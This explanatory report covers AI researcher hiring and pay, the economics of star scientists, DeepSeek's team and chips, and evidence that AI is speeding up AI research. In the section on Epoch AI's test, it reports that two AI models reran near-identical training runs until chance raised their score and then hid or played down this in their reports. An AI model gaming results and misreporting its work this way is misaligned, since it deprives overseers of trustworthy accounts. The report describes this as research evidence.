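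Alphabet's shares were down about 5.9 percent during trading on 22 June, the Monday after the Shazeer and Jumper announcements. With roughly 12 billion shares, the company's market value had fallen by about $260 billion, nearly a hundred times the price of the Character.AI deal. An analyst quoted by Quartz (2026) said the exits raised concern that Google was losing the contest for talent.

Investors had other concerns that day. Microsoft's chief executive had just argued in an interview that AI models were becoming interchangeable, and Alphabet had raised $141 billion in debt and equity since October. Investors also disagreed about the departures. In *Alphabet*, Morningstar kept its estimate of the shares' fair value at $433 and called the fall a buying opportunity. The shares fell again in August, by more than 4 percent, when Google announced Dean's departure and Hassabis's new role together.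 These falls reflected investors' fears, and Google's return to first place in October suggests that some of those fears were excessive.

### What happens when a star dies or moves

One difficulty with Google's case is that people often change jobs because a project is going badly, so a decline after they leave may have started earlier. Economists have avoided this problem by studying exceptional scientists who died suddenly, because a sudden death is unrelated to how the work was going.

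In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who had died early and unexpectedly with the co-authors of similar scientists who were still alive. The bereaved co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The effect depended more on whether a co-author worked on similar ideas to the scientist who died than on whether they worked in the same place, so the co-authors had probably lost a source of ideas.

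If 100 people at Google had worked closely with Shazeer and each became 5 to 8 percent less productive, Google would lose the work of five to eight people, plus his own. That loss is real but small for a laboratory with thousands of staff. It could be larger if his decisions directed everyone else's work, an effect that publication counts would not capture well.

A later paper, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, looked at whole fields after 452 such deaths. Collaborators published less in the star's field, but outsiders published about 8 percent more, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. The researchers concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star. A lab leader's departure might similarly make room for ideas he had resisted, although nobody has shown that this happened at Google.

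For Google, a move to OpenAI resembles a death in one respect, because confidentiality rules stop Shazeer from discussing his new work with his old team. The effect on the field is quite different, since he goes on working. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Bhaven Sampat studied moves in a sample of 9,483 elite life scientists. When a star changed institutions, researchers at the new one cited the star's earlier papers much more, while researchers at the old one cited them about as often as before, so the new employer gained knowledge and the old one kept most of it. Those papers were already public, whereas frontier labs keep many of their methods secret, so a recruit may add even more to what a lab knows.

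People who change employers do not always perform as well in the new job. Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda (2008) followed star Wall Street analysts and found that their performance fell when they changed firms and stayed lower for at least five years. Analysts who brought colleagues with them, or joined a firm with better resources, showed no significant fall. Shazeer met both conditions when he returned to Google in 2024.

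### Do teams matter more than stars?

Google's recovery fits the argument that Sanders and Schneier made in *Nature* four months before Shazeer left. They call the idea of an engineer with ten times the impact of his peers a legend, and argue that strong institutions outlast any individual. The most-cited scientists tend to have their greatest impact with papers that have many authors, and Nobel laureates now publish in larger teams than they once did. They cite DeepMind as one example of a strong institution, for its work on AlphaFold.

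Their advice is mainly for universities, which they say should raise pay for doctoral students and junior researchers and limit pay growth for prominent professors. They add that researchers also value being able to publish, and companies that allow it can hire them for about 20 percent less than companies that do not.

However, the size of a team does not show how easily its members could be replaced. A film needs hundreds of people, but replacing the director changes it more than replacing an electrician. Shazeer's two solo papers also show that one person can still produce ideas that a whole industry adopts. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects and found that large teams tended to develop existing ideas, while small teams more often disrupted them.

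*The Economics of Superstars* (1981), by the economist Sherwin Rosen, explains why small differences in talent can produce huge differences in pay. When one person's work reaches a very large market, being slightly better is worth a lot. The same is true when one person's decisions direct a very large budget. Alphabet expects to invest about $200 billion in 2026, and the $2.7 billion Shazeer deal equals 1.4 percent of that. If his judgement made one year's investment 1.4 percent more productive, the deal would have paid for itself, and he wouldn't need to be ten times better than anyone else. If his decisions affected only a tenth of the investment, they would have to make that part about 14 percent more productive, which is much harder to believe.

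Even if the 2024 deal was worth the money to Google, it may have added little to AI research as a whole. It probably added more than Shazeer's 2026 move did, because it took him from a struggling startup to a lab with far more computing power, where he could work on frontier models. In 2026 he went from one leading lab to another with similar resources, so the main effect on the field will come from whatever he knows that OpenAI had not yet worked out.

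## DeepSeek and the claim that a few hundred researchers set the pace

Google's $2.7 billion deal for Noam Shazeer makes most sense if very few people can do work like his. Many in the industry believe this, and often cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose small team nearly matched the best American models in January 2025. If a few hundred people set the pace of AI progress, then moving them between companies could change how soon advanced AI arrives. That depends largely on how well chips, published methods and AI systems can substitute for these researchers.

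### How many people matter

In May 2025, Reuters reported estimates of between a few dozen and about a thousand for the number of researchers behind the main advances in language models. The lowest estimates sometimes cover only one company. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on hiring in China, compares AI companies with early chipmakers and argues that in both industries a few dozen core staff hold the technology. In the same article, a recruiter at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said the company's 2024 list of core researchers to pursue had a few hundred names. A headhunter called York said only 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining.

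None of these figures comes from a full count, and a headhunter has reason to describe candidates as rare. Reported pay gives some support to York's claim. Another headhunter said that each large Chinese company has 10 to 20 people earning more than 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) a year. Ten such companies would have 100 to 200 such people, although high pay may reflect reputation as much as ability.

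York's figure also depends on how many people have had the chance to learn. People can practise leading a training run on 10,000 chips only at a company that owns that many. Few companies do, and only a handful of people at each get to direct a run. In 2024, experience with 1,000 chips was still scarce in China. When Liu Yu, a research director at the AI company SenseTime who had used more than 4,000, left to found a startup, many investors pursued him. The pool of people with this experience should grow as more companies buy large clusters.

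### DeepSeek's team and its chips

Liang Wenfeng, who runs a Chinese hedge fund, founded DeepSeek in 2023. The company released a general model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model called R1 a month later. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then the best-known reasoning model, on mathematics and coding tests.

In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, traced the careers of more than 200 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and nearly a quarter had spent time at US institutions. DeepSeek therefore got close to the frontier mostly with people American labs were not bidding for. This is evidence against the narrowest versions of the claim, in which a few dozen known stars are indispensable.

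DeepSeek did have plenty of chips for a startup. Liang's hedge fund had reportedly bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export to China. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the final training run used 2,048 chips for 2.8 million chip-hours in total, which would cost about $5.6 million to rent. That figure excludes salaries and earlier experiments. If the final run took between a tenth and a quarter of DeepSeek's research computing, as it did at the companies Denain and Wu examined, all of that computing would cost roughly $22 million to $56 million, at most about 1 percent of OpenAI's research computing bill in 2024.

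Part of the saving came from V3's design. The model has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word it processes. DeepSeek's researchers refined this approach, which others had invented, and got more from each chip.

### The authors who left

Larger companies soon began recruiting DeepSeek's staff. Wang Bingxuan, a core author of its first language model, went to Tencent, according to *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026). Luo Fuli, a main contributor to V3, joined the electronics maker Xiaomi for a reported salary of at least 10 million yuan. Guo Daya, a lead author of the R1 paper, went to ByteDance. His total pay package was rumoured to be nearly 100 million yuan (about $14 million), but nobody has confirmed this.

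DeepSeek still finished its next major model, V4. The V4 technical report lists nearly 300 authors and marks ten of them as departed. Those ten worked on V4 before leaving, so a later model will be a clearer test of how well DeepSeek does without them. The departures did not deter investors, since the company was reportedly seeking 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion.

Liang said that keeping the team stable was perhaps DeepSeek's only major challenge, and that money and other resources were easy to get by comparison. He added that share options, which the new funding made valuable, had greatly reduced the risk of people leaving.

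ByteDance protects itself differently. Its model division, Seed, lost nearly 70 key technical staff in 2025, according to 华尔街见闻. An employee said Seed deliberately keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can carry on if a competitor hires away the other. Keeping two teams is expensive, but it suggests that a rich company can make even its best people replaceable.

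### How researchers and computing power combine

Economists describe how two inputs jointly produce something with a production function. A common one for AI research is

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r)

Here *Y* is research output, *L* is the number of researchers and *K* is computing power. All three equal 1 at the start, so *L* = 10 means ten times as many researchers as now. The weight *a* is the importance of researchers relative to computing power. The number *r* determines how easily one input replaces the other, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution, *s* = 1/(1 − *r*). When *s* is below 1, each input is of little use without the other, but when it is above 1, plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

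Suppose both inputs matter equally, so *a* = 0.5, and a lab gets ten times the researchers but no more chips. If *s* = 0.5, then *r* = −1, and 10^−1 is 0.1. Half of 0.1 plus half of 1 is 0.55, and raising that to the power −1 gives about 1.8. At *s* = 1, the formula becomes the square root of (*L* × *K*), which gives about 3.2.

| Elasticity *s* | Output with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With unlimited researchers |
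|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

The elasticity matters a lot for a hundredfold increase, but very little for the changes that poaching causes. A lab that loses a tenth of its researchers loses about 5 percent of its output in all three rows. If DeepSeek's 300 authors were equally productive, losing ten would reduce its output by less than 2 percent. If each of those ten did the work of ten colleagues, the loss would be 13 to 15 percent, again almost regardless of *s*. For poaching, the important unknowns are how much researchers differ in productivity and how much weight they have relative to chips.

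### Estimates for AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate *s* for frontier labs. Whitfill and Wu collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and computing power for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

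They assumed that a company buys the cheapest mix of staff and computing that will do the job. If so, it should buy more computing per employee when wages rise relative to computing prices, and the size of this response gives *s*. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to computing prices and computing per employee rises by 2 percent, *s* is 2.

The answer depends on the measure of computing power. Whitfill and Wu first used the raw amount. They then used the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its best models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

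| Data | *s* with raw computing power | *s* with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Google DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimate of the elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments.

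The two approaches disagree because two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of computing became much cheaper, and labs bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substituting computing for researchers. But models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive. Labs kept paying for these experiments and spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if researchers could not work without full-size experiments.

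The data are too weak to settle the matter. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and many of the wages come from job adverts and websites such as Glassdoor. Whitfill and Wu also assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every lab in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI used far more computing for research than for final training runs that year. The error would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The estimate based on near-frontier experiments is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of such experiments never changed.

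The high estimates are also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu say their checks gave similar results, but the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, so on that calculation researchers and computing are weak complements. In a later article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve it. A lab could, for example, give similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress.

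### How know-how spreads

Researchers call the choices behind a model its recipe. These include the model's size, the mix of data, the order of the training stages, and many smaller tricks. One full experiment to test such choices on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing power, according to 华尔街见闻.

Two Chinese cases show what a recruit can contribute. Zhou Chang, who had led Alibaba's training of models that handle images as well as text, moved to ByteDance in 2024. The article credits him with rapid progress that later became the basis for Seedance, ByteDance's successful video generator. Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to GLM-4.5 at Z.ai, which was particularly strong in coding, joined Moonshot AI in 2026. He worked on the coding abilities of Kimi K3, which outscored Meta's model that July. These accounts come from people in the industry, who cannot know how well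 ByteDance and Moonshot would have done without the two recruits.

Knowledge also leaks before anyone changes jobs, because some candidates describe their current team's methods in interviews. The article calls this the most frequent source of leaked technical details. A company may learn which methods a rival has abandoned even if it hires none of the people it interviews.

DeepSeek published an explanation of how it had trained R1 by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and coding problems, and released the model's weights. Other labs could then copy the method without hiring the researchers who developed it, much as Meta had used Shazeer's published ideas.

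Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. DeepSeek demonstrated it by training small models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The small models became much better at mathematics without going through R1's original training. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied deliberately copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that its training data from the web might contain text from OpenAI's models.

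With so many routes open, leads tend to be short. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the start of 2026. Release dates may understate the gap, since a lab can use a model internally for months before releasing it.

A recruit's memory of a former employer's recipe therefore loses much of its value within a year, even if no noncompete delays the move. Good judgement about what to try next stays valuable for longer. The 华尔街见闻 article argues that the spread of recipes between companies raises the limit of what the whole industry can achieve, but copying mostly helps companies that are behind catch up, unless it frees their chips for new experiments.

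### Evidence that AI is replacing researchers

All of these estimates assume that researchers are human. If AI systems can do the same work, *L* can grow tenfold without any hiring, and the elasticity matters far more.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had the equivalent of two and a half people working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal test results, staff numbers and computing use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

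Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

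Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling the researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026) explains step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing for training. If only the methods improve faster, they must do so two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
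2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. With equal weights and *s* = 1, research labour must grow by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so the necessary increase keeps growing. Cotra's rough guess for the present is ten times.

Anthropic employees informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity. The result also depends on the elasticity, *s*. At *s* = 2, the second step would require only about three to six times the labour. At *s* = 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research output, which is the bottom of the range Cotra needs. If AI labour caused most of the acceleration, an elasticity far below 1 is hard to believe.

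Low elasticities could still be consistent with the acceleration if computing power for experiments also grew. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but a lab whose researchers work faster also has good reason to buy more chips for experiments. To account for this, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so doubling the computing power for experiments raises progress by 37 percent and doubling labour raises it by 46 percent. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration. However, the extra chips would still be partly a consequence of AI, since they became worth buying only because the researchers had more ideas to test.

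#### Choosing experiments

Companies pay the most for researchers who know which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming, using eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. A human or an AI model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt could use one advanced chip for up to 40 hours.

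Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared 20 AI models with the best human attempt. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, measured by the computing needed to reach the same score (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An AI attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores, regardless of computing used, improved steadily without a similar acceleration.

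This is good evidence that judgement can replace chips, since choosing experiments better saved more than half the computing. But the problems were small and came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The models were also worse than the best humans at telling a real improvement from random variation.

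Jaffe and Sherburn found no new inventions in the 540 AI submissions they classified, or in the human ones. Like the AIs, the human experts mostly combined known methods. The lack of inventions may therefore be due more to the problems or the limited time than to a particular weakness of AI.

#### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether AI models can invent new methods. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 chip-hours to develop a new way of improving an already trained model. Human researchers had recently published such a method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but neither AI had seen the paper or could search the internet.

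GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and seems to be copied from older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and hid or played down the repetition in their reports. A human would have to check all such work, which reduces the time it saves.

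GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, two newer models that had probably seen the paper in training, could not match its result. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. A published paper evidently leaves out some of what a person needs to know to make its method work, which helps explain why companies hire authors whose papers anyone can read. However, this evidence comes from a single research problem, and the newer models did better than the older ones.

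The results of *TasteVal* and Epoch AI's test are compatible. AI can now search efficiently for improvements when someone has defined the problem and the score, but it is much weaker at producing a new method on its own. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, models AI research as a set of tasks that complement one another, so the tasks that still need humans limit what the rest can contribute. The people who can do those tasks then become more important as AI takes over the others.

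#### What happens to the value of a researcher

A shortage of computing power could still reverse that effect. Suppose AI makes every human researcher ten times as productive while the number of chips stays the same. With equal weights, an additional researcher adds about 6.6 times as much output as before if *s* = 2, and 3.2 times as much if *s* = 1. If *s* = 0.5, an additional researcher adds only a third as much as before, because too few chips are available.

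Pay for AI researchers in China has recently risen, as the higher elasticities would predict. An ordinary model researcher there could expect more than 2 million yuan a year in 2026, up from more than 1 million in 2025, according to 华尔街见闻. But Tencent had also begun to recruit aggressively, and several startups had just raised large sums, so pay might have doubled even if AI had not made researchers more productive.

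## What a billion-dollar offer says about a company's beliefs

In 2025, Meta reportedly offered the researcher Andrew Tulloch up to $1.5 billion. The offer is weak evidence that Meta thinks AGI is near and that the winner will take most of the reward, because a company with its computing budget could justify the offer without believing either. Observers often infer such beliefs from very high pay, and they usually cite this offer, reasoning that a company would not otherwise pay so much for one person.

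### The offer to Andrew Tulloch

Tulloch worked at Meta for more than a decade, moved to OpenAI, and then co-founded the startup Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In the summer of 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg had tried to buy the startup and, when that failed, had approached its staff. Boss Hunting quotes the Journal as putting Tulloch's package at "as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years". He would have earned that much only with top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance. The Journal's sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter.

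Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that any pay package depended on a rising share price. He also denied that Meta had tried to buy Thinking Machines, according to Gulf News' *Who is Andrew Tulloch?* His remark about the share price is compatible with the Journal's account, in which the top figure also depended on the stock.

Tulloch turned the offer down. A few months later he joined Meta after all, for undisclosed pay, according to a later Journal report cited in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026). He announced his departure in September 2026 without naming a new employer, and Albergotti found it unclear why he left. Gizmodo's *Andrew Tulloch, Poster Child for Out-of-Control AI Spending, Reportedly Quits Meta* puts his stay at about ten months. If he had joined on the reported terms and earned the money evenly over six years, he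 would have left with at most $210 million.

### From pay to beliefs

Journalists and economists have connected billion-dollar offers with AGI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that competition for top researchers has intensified as many developers believe AGI is near. Many in the industry also think models will soon start to improve themselves.

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) explains why that belief would raise pay. A company that automated large parts of human labour could win tens of trillions of dollars a year, so even a slightly better chance of winning would be worth a lot. If the prize were $10 trillion, a researcher who raised a company's chance of winning it by one hundredth of a percentage point would be worth $1 billion to the company.

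A belief in AGI would therefore be enough to explain the offer to Tulloch. To infer the belief from the offer, an observer also has to show that a company without that belief would have been unlikely to offer so much.

### The offer beside Meta's computing budget

Over six years, $1.5 billion comes to $250 million a year. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Meta planned up to $145 billion of capital spending that year, mostly related to AI. Tulloch's pay would have been 0.17 percent of that. As with Shazeer, he would have been worth the price even without AGI if he made the computing power 0.17 percent more useful. The required improvement would have been 0.35 percent based on the $72 billion Meta spent in 2025, the year of the offer.

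No researcher influences everything that Meta builds, and many of its chips choose advertisements and videos. The necessary improvement grows as his influence shrinks:

| Share of the spending that his work affects | Improvement needed if Meta spends $145 billion | Improvement needed if Meta spends $72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.17 percent | 0.35 percent |
| One tenth | 1.7 percent | 3.5 percent |
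| One hundredth | 17 percent | 35 percent |

The figures in the last row are high but not absurd for someone who decides which experiments a large team runs, and are harder to believe for someone who only carries out part of that work.

Meta would also have to compare Tulloch with the next-best person it could hire for less. In an example from Epoch AI, a lab has enough chips for ten large experiments. A very good researcher gets useful results from two of them, and an exceptional one from three. Hiring several very good researchers doesn't get the lab the third result, because they would all tend to find the same two. The lab might therefore pay far more for the exceptional researcher, even though the difference in ability is modest.

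Zuckerberg defended his offers in much the same way in July 2025. In an interview that Siegler quotes, he said that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing should do "whatever it takes" to get the 50 or 70 best researchers. The Information reports that he called their pay "quite small" compared with the investment in data centres.

That is true of one researcher but less obvious for a whole team. If 70 people each earned $250 million a year, Meta would pay $17.5 billion, or 12 percent of its planned capital spending for 2026. Most reported offers were much smaller. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) cites a Wired report of packages of up to $300 million over four years, though others dispute the figure. At that rate, 70 people would cost $5.25 billion a year, or 3.6 percent of that spending.

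These calculations depend on the assumption that the computing power is worth at least what Meta pays for it. Meta may be buying so many chips because its leaders expect AGI, but in that case the chip budget is the evidence of their belief, and the researchers' pay adds little.

### A worked example of the inference

Imagine 1,000 companies as rich as Meta, of which 300 expect AGI soon and expect the winner to take most. Suppose 60 percent of these believers would make a billion-dollar offer, and 40 percent of the other 700 would too, for ordinary competitive reasons. Then 180 believers and 280 others would make the offer, so by Bayes' rule, an observer who sees one should raise the probability that the company is a believer from 30 percent to about 39 percent.

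In that case, 180 believers and 280 other companies make offers, so 39 percent of the 460 companies making offers hold the belief. An observer who started at 30 percent should raise that estimate by only nine percentage points.

The result depends mainly on how often ordinary competition produces such an offer:

| Companies without the belief that would make the offer | Chance that a company making the offer holds the belief |
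|---|---|
| 60 percent | 30 percent |
| 40 percent | 39 percent |
| 20 percent | 56 percent |
| 6 percent | 81 percent |

People who treat the offer as strong evidence are in effect assuming something close to the last row. All these percentages are invented, but the upper rows are more plausible for Meta because the offer was small compared with its other spending. The last row might fit a startup that committed a tenth of its cash to one person.

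Meta's denial weakens the evidence further. Suppose a newspaper would have reported such an offer from one in five of the companies that made none. The reports would then cover 204 believers and 364 others, and the chance that a company in the news holds the belief would fall from 39 to 36 percent.

Further offers add less evidence than they seem to. Meta's offers came from one campaign directed by one chief executive, so once an observer knows about the campaign, the tenth offer reveals almost nothing new about what he believes. In the example, believers are 1.5 times as likely as others to make an offer. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each of ten offers would leave an observer 96 percent sure that the chief executive is a believer, but this would wrongly treat each offer as independent evidence.

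### Other reasons to pay so much

The most straightforward alternative explanation is that skilled researchers and computing power make each other more valuable. Epoch AI adds Rosen's superstar effect, in which a large market magnifies differences in pay. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, and the same few models serve all of them, so one researcher's improvement can reach every user. Actors can likewise reach far more people than truck drivers can, and an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times the median for actors, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers. The effect requires a very large market, which Meta already has, but not AGI.

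A company may also pay to keep someone away from its competitors. The Independent suggested that even if the right recruit cost more than a billion dollars, at least no one else in the industry could hire him. Tulloch was a founder of a possible competitor, so hiring him would have weakened that company as well as strengthened Meta. This motive is strongest in a winner-take-all contest, but companies in ordinary markets have it too.

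An offer made in shares can look more expensive than it is. If Meta had offered Tulloch $750 million in shares and their price had then doubled, he would have had $1.5 billion, twice the value of what Meta gave up when it made the offer. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because each then owns a slightly smaller part of the company. Managers have more reason to pay in shares when they think the shares are overpriced, and managers who think that are unlikely to expect a huge windfall from AGI.

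Part of a recruit's value may come from how other people react to the hire. Axios noted in June 2026 that one or two important recruits can attract more, and investors may take a famous name as a sign that a company is serious. This explanation fits the Tulloch offer poorly, because Meta did not announce the offer and ridiculed the report of it. It fits Meta's published list of recruits better.

Companies also copy each other's pay. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, OpenAI built its own lab partly with very large pay packages, so Meta may simply have been matching and then exceeding the market price. Bidders can also all be wrong. Sanders and Schneier think technology companies are paying for the legend of the lone genius, which would be a mistaken belief about people, not about AGI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that AI companies are prone to overconfidence and to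 the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder to be the one who most overestimated the value of what was for sale.

### Terms that would reveal more

The detailed terms of a contract can separate these explanations better than the total can.

| Term | More likely if the company expects AGI soon | More likely in ordinary competition | Tulloch's reported offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vesting | Most of the pay comes in the first year or two | The pay comes evenly over four years or more | At least six years |
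| Form of pay | Cash, because the company wants to keep shares that it expects to soar | Shares, because they tie the recruit to the company | Bonuses and stock |
| Milestones | A bonus for a technical result, such as a model that can do most AI research itself | A bonus for the share price or a good annual review | Top bonuses, with unknown conditions, and the share price |
| Start date | Large extra payments for starting within days | Willingness to wait for months | Unknown |

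The length of the Tulloch package counts slightly against the usual inference. A company that expected AI to replace its researchers by 2028 would have little reason to offer one of them a contract until 2031. But Meta may have wanted a long contract mainly to stop Tulloch from leaving, or expected to need people like him after building AGI.

Fortune (2026) reports that Google and Meta have offered AI researchers large stock packages with accelerated vesting. The companies may think that the next two years matter most, or they may just be trying to outbid startups, whose shares could eventually be worth billions but are riskier.

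The form of pay is hard to interpret without knowing how much cash a company has. A startup that expects AGI next year may still pay in shares because it has nothing else to offer. For a company as profitable as Meta, a clause tying pay to milestones would reveal more about its beliefs, especially if it specified a technical goal and a date. No such clause has become public in the Tulloch case.

### Spending, debt and forecasts

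Capital spending is better evidence of a company's beliefs than pay, because it is hundreds of times larger and hard to reverse. But data centres built for AGI can also serve today's customers, so a company might build them without expecting AGI. Spending that a company's existing business cannot cover is stronger evidence. OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, roughly 150 percent of its revenue, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Meta, by contrast, could fund its AI spending from a large advertising business. Yet spending more than a company earns does not by itself show that it expects AGI, since young drug companies also spend more on research than they earn, and they expect only a successful drug.

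The same article notes that in early 2025 investors valued Anthropic at about 30 times its last annual revenue, OpenAI at 75 times and xAI at 800 times. These valuations reflect investors' expectations, which may differ from those of the companies' leaders.

Borrowing is evidence of what a company believes because it has to repay lenders whether or not AGI arrives. Alphabet raised $141 billion in debt and equity in the months before June 2026. Long contracts are evidence for a similar reason, and Anthropic has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. Managers who accept such obligations must expect much more revenue from AI. But they could earn it by selling better versions of today's models in a market with several successful companies.

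Executives' forecasts are the most direct evidence of what a company believes, but also the easiest to produce. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes from them that AI leaders appear to believe the race to AGI will decide humanity's fate. Hassabis has predicted a change ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and Altman has predicted a space colony. Such forecasts help attract money and staff, so an executive has reason to make them even when unsure.

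Warnings are somewhat harder to dismiss as salesmanship. In 2023 Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, a risk few companies would want associated with their product. A warning can still make a product sound impressive, but it also makes regulation more likely.

### What researchers expect for themselves

Researchers' decisions depend on their own expectations, which may differ from their employers'. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some think they have a shrinking amount of time in which their expertise will command a premium. They worry that AI systems will take over more of the work and reduce their bargaining power. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to wealthy technology workers, said that even clients with very successful careers often ask what would happen if that changed.

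This worry could make researchers more willing to move. A researcher who earns a premium of $10 million a year and expects it to last 20 years expects $200 million in total, before discounting. If the premium will last only three years, the total is $30 million, and a year spent on an unsuccessful startup uses up a third of it. A researcher who expects the premium to end that soon has reason to want cash, quick vesting or a long contract that the employer cannot end early. The employer may not share the worry, so a researcher's demand for quick money is weak evidence of the company's view of AGI.

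Epoch AI expects the best researchers to become even more valuable, because research increasingly consists of managing many AI agents. It suggests that paying them $100 million a year might not be enough. This forecast and a forecast of falling pay could both be right, if pay rises first and falls later.

According to Axios, some researchers moved because they wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public. They needed only to believe that the share price would rise. Others care about influence over what a lab builds or the freedom to follow their own technical approach. Access to chips also matters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that having "the most compute per researcher" helps Meta attract the best people.

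People often move for several of these reasons at once. Lilian Weng, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, left in the summer of 2026, saying the role was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. She may have chosen this work because she believes it will soon transform the field, or just because it was the focused job she wanted.

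Tulloch's refusal is equally hard to interpret. Thinking Machines had just raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, as the Independent noted, so each percent he owned was worth $120 million on paper. He may have expected to earn more by staying, or doubted that Meta's shares would rise enough to deliver the full $1.5 billion. He may also have preferred to work with his co-founders. Something changed before he joined Meta a few months later, but we can't tell what from the move alone.

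### The employee stakes at Anthropic's listing

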